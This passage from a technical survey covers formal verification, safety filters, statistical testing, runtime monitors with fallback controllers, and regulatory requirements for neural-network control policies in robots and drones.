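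Yang and colleagues also relaxed the condition. Earlier methods required $V$ to decrease throughout the box, even in states from which the system would leave the box. They require a decrease only where $V$ is below a threshold, and check that the next state stays in the box. In a simple two-dimensional example, this enlarges the proven region by 27%, from a disc to the surrounding square.

When the policy acts on an estimate of the state, the proof must cover both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. Yang and colleagues verified two such systems. One was a pendulum that measured only its angle and whose motor could supply at most a third of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The other was a simulated drone that moved in a vertical plane and measured its distance to the ground along six rays. Verification took 94 seconds for the pendulum and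 8.9 hours for the drone.

Both proofs assume exact sensor readings. They show that the estimator's error dies out after a wrong initial guess, but they don't cover noise, bias or delay. This omission is serious because a loop with an optimal estimator can have almost no margin for error.

### How far the proofs have come since 2024

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) made verification faster by training on the verifier's bounds. The method divides the box of states into smaller boxes during training and adjusts the weights until the guaranteed bounds are good enough in most of them, rather than correcting individual bad states. The verifier then starts from these smaller boxes. For the drone with the distance sensor, verification time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8, with another two hours for training, and the proven region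 grew 164-fold by volume.

This region has eight dimensions, so even a 164-fold increase in volume makes it less than twice as wide in each direction.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) focused on enlarging the region of starting states from which the controller stabilizes the system. Their method trains on states inside and outside the current estimate of this region, and expands the training box to contain the trajectories that converge. For the cart-pole, the region had about 330 times the volume of the best earlier one, which makes it about four times as wide in each direction. But verification took 21 hours, partly because the system runs in continuous time, so the condition to be checked involves derivatives that are hard to bound.

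Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, added disturbances of limited size, such as an unknown load. The loop then converges only to a neighbourhood of the target. A theorem in the tutorial by Li and colleagues (2026) shows why. If a disturbance can raise $V$ by at most $\nu$ per step, then

$$V(s_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(s_t) + \nu,$$

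and $V$ eventually falls to about $\nu/\kappa$ or lower. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.02$, that is 0.2. In principle, engineers could treat a bounded sensor error as such a disturbance, but the verifier would then have to check every combination of state and error.

| System | Variables | Policy receives | What the researchers proved | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Exact state | Convergence (Shi and colleagues) | 2 seconds |
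| Cart-pole | 4 | Exact state | Convergence (Shi and colleagues) | 3 seconds |
| Cart-pole, much larger region | 4 | Exact state | Convergence to a small region (Li and colleagues, 2025) | 21 hours |
| Drone in a plane | 6 | Exact state | Convergence (Shi and colleagues) | 49 seconds |
| Drone in a plane | 8, including estimation errors | Distance readings | Convergence (Shi and colleagues) | 0.8 hours |
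| Robot arm with disturbances | 8 | Exact state | Convergence to a neighbourhood (Wei and colleagues) | 9.5 hours |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | Exact state | Nothing (Li and colleagues, 2025) | – |

For the 12-variable drone, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated more than a million trajectories from inside the estimated region, and all of them converged. Longer searches still often found states that violated the Lyapunov condition, so this Lyapunov function can't prove that the policy is stable, although it may well be.

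The number of boxes is the main obstacle. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives $10^8$ boxes for eight variables, $10^{18}$ for the two-legged walker's 18 and $10^{54}$ for the humanoid's 54. Verifiers split boxes only where necessary, but Shi and colleagues' verifier still examined 2.7 billion boxes for the eight-variable drone. Wei and colleagues show that bounds on second derivatives halve the exponent in the worst case. That helps a great deal with eight variables but would still leave about $10^{27}$ boxes for the humanoid.

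The systems in the table also never touch the ground while they move, so the proofs avoid the sudden changes that make legged robots difficult. Each proof is about a set of equations, not the physical robot. For example, the Lyapunov benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) again uses the planar drone, but replaces the real physics with a small neural network so that verifiers don't have to handle trigonometric functions. Before a proof for this network could apply to a drone, someone would have to bound the difference between the network and the drone's actual motion.

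*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) expands the region of proven stability beyond the states used in training without retraining the networks, but leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

The same verifier can also check whether trajectories converge. Li and colleagues (2026) give a condition under which any two nearby trajectories approach each other, using a measure of distance that may vary from state to state. The condition involves both a state and a displacement from it, which doubles the number of variables, to 36 for the walker. A steady gait would fail this test, as it would fail a test for incremental stability.

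### Finding the safe region of a finished policy

These methods train the policy and the proof together, so they don't help someone who already has a policy. Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, start from a finished policy that turns or moves an object to a goal. Their Lyapunov function is the total squared distance to the goal over the rest of the trajectory:

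$$V(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} d(s_t)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V(s_t) = d(s_t)^2 + V(s_{t+1}).$$

If the goal is stable, this sum is finite for exactly those starting states from which the policy reaches the goal, so the function describes the whole region of attraction. It resembles the value a critic learns, but without discounting. With the second equation, a network can learn $V$ from single steps instead of long simulations.

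The researchers trained 48 policies with PPO, SAC, TD3 and TRPO. The tasks involved either rotation alone or position and orientation together, each in a plane and in space. Nine policies failed a basic numerical test of stability at the goal, including all six SAC and TD3 policies for position and orientation in space, which settled near the goal without reaching it. Shifting the output of these six policies so that they would stay at the goal made the goal unstable, and the method could not give a region for them.

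For the other 39, the estimated regions were at least as large as those from two standard Lyapunov functions, to within a few sample points. However, Tariq and colleagues formally verified only the policies for rotation in a plane, where the state is a single angle. For the other policies, they relied on random samples and a search for violations. Their main theorem would guarantee the regions if the network's error were below 0.005 everywhere. This requirement is very strict, since $V$ reaches 265, and they don't know of any trained network that meets it.

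They also tested motors that were too strong, too weak or misaligned. For 21 of 32 misaligned systems, the original region no longer satisfied the Lyapunov conditions. All the sampled starts in these regions still converged, so the policies remained usable, but the original argument for trusting them no longer held. The researchers could calculate a new region without retraining the policy, but this took between 2.5 and 6.7 hours when they had to train or refit the network. That is practical for a known, permanent fault but much too slow for one that develops while the robot is moving.

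### Policies with stability built in

A different approach is to restrict the policy to a form that can only produce stable motion. Stölzle, Rusch and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Move in Rhythm*, did this for repeating motions such as wiping, sweeping and swimming. Their policy has three parts:

1. An invertible network translates the robot's position into new coordinates.
2. In these coordinates, a simple oscillator determines the velocity. Points inside a certain circle spiral out to it, and points outside spiral in.
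3. The policy translates this velocity back into a velocity for the robot.

Training adjusts the translation between coordinates so that the oscillator's circular cycle becomes the demonstrated motion, such as the stroke of a turtle's flipper. Because the translation is smooth and invertible, convergence in the new coordinates implies convergence in the original ones. Stölzle and colleagues prove that every trajectory approaches the cycle exponentially, unless it starts exactly at the centre of the oscillator. Rhythmic motions can have this form of stability, which allows differences in timing to persist.

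The guarantee concerns the velocity the policy commands, which the robot may not follow exactly. A soft robot arm oscillated around its path because of errors in its low-level controller. A swimming robot couldn't keep up at high speeds because its motors were too slow, although it returned to the cycle. A Kuka arm with a broom tracked less accurately than the other industrial arm in the tests but completed its task reliably and recovered from disturbances. A gap between commanded and actual motion could make a walking robot fall, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a fall.

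*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by adding an adaptive controller beneath the imitation policy. The policy gives the commands and is trained to limit the growth of its own errors. The controller compensates for disturbances and model errors, so that the real system behaves nearly as the model predicts. The error bounds for the two layers combine into one bound for the whole system. The tests were numerical, and the proof relies on assumptions about the uncertainty that engineers would have to check for each robot.

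For diffusion policies, the theory is at an earlier stage. Lauzier, Girard and Ferland (2025), in *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies*, consider a linear system that keeps moving while the policy is still refining its action. Suppose one variable follows $\dot x = Ax + Bu$ and the expert applies $u = -Kx$. If the demonstrated actions vary around this rule with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the policy's action follows

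$$\dot u = -\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,(u + Kx).$$

More variable demonstrations make the policy slower to adopt the expert's action. If the system is unstable without control ($A > 0$) and the expert stabilises it, the learned loop is stable when $\sigma < 1/\sqrt{A}$. For $A = 2$, the limit is about 0.71, and faster refinement raises it.

This is a useful hint that fast, unstable robots need more consistent demonstrations, but it is far from a guarantee, because Lauzier and colleagues leave out the random part of the refinement and consider only linear systems. Their summary also wrongly lists every system with $A < 0$ as stable whatever the expert does. With $A = -1$, $B = 1$ and $K = -2$, the expert's own loop and the imitation are both unstable.

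### Staying safe without converging

Preventing injury often doesn't require convergence. A robot that never comes within half a metre of a person can't hit them, however erratically it moves elsewhere. To prove this kind of safety, engineers use a barrier function $h$, which is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. In continuous time, a standard condition is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

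where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The system may approach the limit, but it must slow down as it gets closer and can't cross it.

Engineers can use the condition as a filter. At each step, the filter replaces any policy action that would break the condition with the closest one that doesn't. The verifier must then show that a permitted action exists in every safe state. Li and colleagues (2026) note that if the action enters the equations linearly, the verifier needs to check only the extreme actions, such as full power in each direction.

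The filter needs the true state, but a robot has only an estimate. Suppose the robot must stay 0.5 metres from a person and its distance estimate can be wrong by 0.1 metres. The rule is then

$$\text{estimated distance} \ge 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 \text{ metres}.$$

More generally, if the state estimate can be wrong by $\varepsilon$ and $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of state, the filter has to keep the estimated $h$ above $L\varepsilon$. The speed limit must shrink as well. With $\alpha = 2$ per second and a stationary person one metre away, a robot with exact measurements may approach at $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$ metre per second. With the estimation error, it may only approach at 0.8. (This assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A real one needs extra distance to brake.)

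The error bound can come from the sensor's specification, from tests against a more accurate instrument or from a proof about the estimator. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) gives such a proof. Its method learns a model of the system, an estimator and a Lyapunov function for the estimation error, which together guarantee that the error shrinks to a limited size. A safety filter that tolerates errors of that size then remains valid. The proof assumes that the learned models are accurate enough, so someone still has to establish their accuracy. Certification can also be computationally demanding, and *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes it as a critical bottleneck for neural controllers and estimators.

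Tests usually give a percentile of the error instead of its true maximum. If 95% of a camera's errors in measuring the distance to a person are below 0.1 metres, a robot that takes 20 readings per second will get a larger error about once per second on average. Brief errors may do no harm because the next reading corrects them, but errors that depend on lighting or viewpoint can last for as long as the person stands in the same place.

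If the bound on estimation error is wrong, the guarantee can fail without warning from the filter. For example, if the estimated distance is 0.25 metres too high, a robot that stops at an estimated 0.6 metres is actually 0.35 metres away, and the filter records no violation. A second sensor of a different type can reveal the error, unless both sensors are wrong in the same way.

### What testing can show

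When no proof is available, engineers must rely on tests. If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of trials, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $n \approx 3/p$. So after $n$ trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing at this confidence level that a policy fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total required rises to about 4.7 million.

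If each trial is a ten-second walk, three million trials would take one robot almost a year of continuous walking. A failure rate of one in a million such walks is still not very safe. A fleet of 500 robots, each walking eight hours a day, would take 1.4 million of these walks a day and could have more than one failure a day at that rate.

Simulation makes millions of trials practical, but the resulting bound applies only to failures in the simulator. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand walks across the same dry laboratory floor provide little evidence about how a robot will walk on a wet one. Random trials provide almost no information about the worst case, as the learned attacks on walking robots showed.

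Chaos also makes accidents hard to investigate. Suppose a robot falls 200 steps after the start of a recording, and an engineer tries to reproduce the fall in simulation from the first recorded state. With Dreamer V3 on the walking task, small errors grow exponentially at a rate of 0.161 per step, so the recorded state would have to be accurate to about $10^{-14}$ for the simulation to follow the real motion for all 200 steps. With a more realistic error of 0.0001, the two separate after about 57 steps.

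Frequent recordings help because the engineer can start a simulation from a state shortly before the fall. The engineer can also learn more by running many simulations from slightly different states, and counting how many end in a fall, than by running just one. This can show that the robot was in a dangerous state, even if no single simulation reproduces what happened.

The second problem is testing a policy after retraining. Suppose the old policy fell in 2% of simulations that started close to the recorded state. One successful run with the new policy is almost no evidence of improvement, because the old policy would have succeeded 98% of the time. It takes about 150 runs without a fall to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 2%.

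Engineers often compare two versions of a policy from the same starting states, so that easy and difficult starts affect both equally. In a chaotic loop, the two runs become unrelated after the prediction horizon, which removes much of this advantage. Comparing the new motion with a stored recording does not help either, because even a harmless change to the weights will produce a different trajectory. Engineers can instead compare failure rates, provided that these are stable from one batch of runs to the next.

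Evidence from the old policy doesn't automatically apply to a retrained one. In Rahn and colleagues' experiments, a single training update could turn a good gait into one that failed. Without a separate argument that the new policy is at least as safe, the count of three million trials restarts from zero after every retraining.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

Engineers can avoid proving anything about the learned policy by adding a simpler fallback controller that they can verify. A monitor checks the state and lets the policy act only while the fallback could still recover from whatever the policy does next. Otherwise, it hands control to the fallback. Control engineers call this a simplex architecture. The guarantee holds even if the policy is chaotic or wrong.

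The system with the limited motor shows how to set the threshold. The fallback $u = -x$ provably recovers from any $x$ up to 3.98. In the worst case, the policy pushes the wrong way with full force, which moves $x$ to $1.2x + 1$. The monitor must therefore act while

$$1.2x + 1 \le 3.98, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x \le 2.48.$$

If the estimate of $x$ can be wrong by 0.1, the threshold falls to 2.38. Delay costs much more:

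| Worst-case steps before the fallback takes over | Largest safe $x$ with exact measurements | Threshold with an error of up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With three steps of delay, the monitor has to intervene before the policy can do much. A fast monitor would therefore help more here than a more accurate sensor. Limiting the policy's force would also help. If the policy can push with at most 0.2, the threshold is still about 1.8 with three steps of delay.

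This works best when a safe fallback is obvious. A robot arm on a fixed base can usually brake and hold its position, and a wheeled robot can stop. A humanoid that stops in mid-stride falls over, so its fallback has to be another balancing controller, a crouch or a controlled fall away from people. Each of these is hard to verify and may not be available at every point in the stride.

A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a proof. If an estimator's predictions and the sensor readings differ by more than the assumed error allows, the robot can slow down before it nears a safety limit. This check misses errors that affect the predictions and the readings equally, such as a constant bias that has become part of the estimate.

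### What the rules require

Rules for machines mostly regulate the limits around a controller rather than its mathematics. The main rules for robots don't limit a policy's Lyapunov exponent or require proof that its trajectories converge.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It has requirements for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. An outside body must assess machine-learning systems that perform a safety function. It is less clear how the term "self-evolving" applies to a network whose weights no longer change after training.

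The regulation also calls for designers to make such machines communicate their planned actions clearly to operators. A robot with a chaotic policy could announce that it is about to carry a box to a shelf, but not where its foot will be in ten seconds.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, now includes rules for robots that share a workspace with people. One method limits the force and pressure of any contact. Another keeps a minimum distance between the robot and the person, which must cover how far both can move before the robot stops. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot takes half a second to react and stop, the person's movement alone accounts for 0.8 metres. The minimum distance also includes an allowance for errors in measuring both positions, which serves the same purpose as the extra 0.1 metres in the barrier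 example.

These methods suit a learned policy because a separate, conventional safety system can enforce them whatever the policy does. But they assume that the robot is safe once it has stopped. Cutting the power is the usual emergency response, but it can make a heavy robot that has to balance fall on someone nearby. ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, and it has to address this hazard.

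Aviation guidance addresses the network itself more directly. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to show that a trained model is stable, meaning that small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output, across all the conditions in which it will operate. The paper covers systems that assist or work with a human, and leaves reinforcement learning for later guidance. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates systems that finish learning before use from those that continue to learn in service, which are harder to assure because they keep changing after they are tested.

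The European definition of stability applies only to the network, so an applicant would also need evidence about the closed loop formed by the policy and the aircraft.
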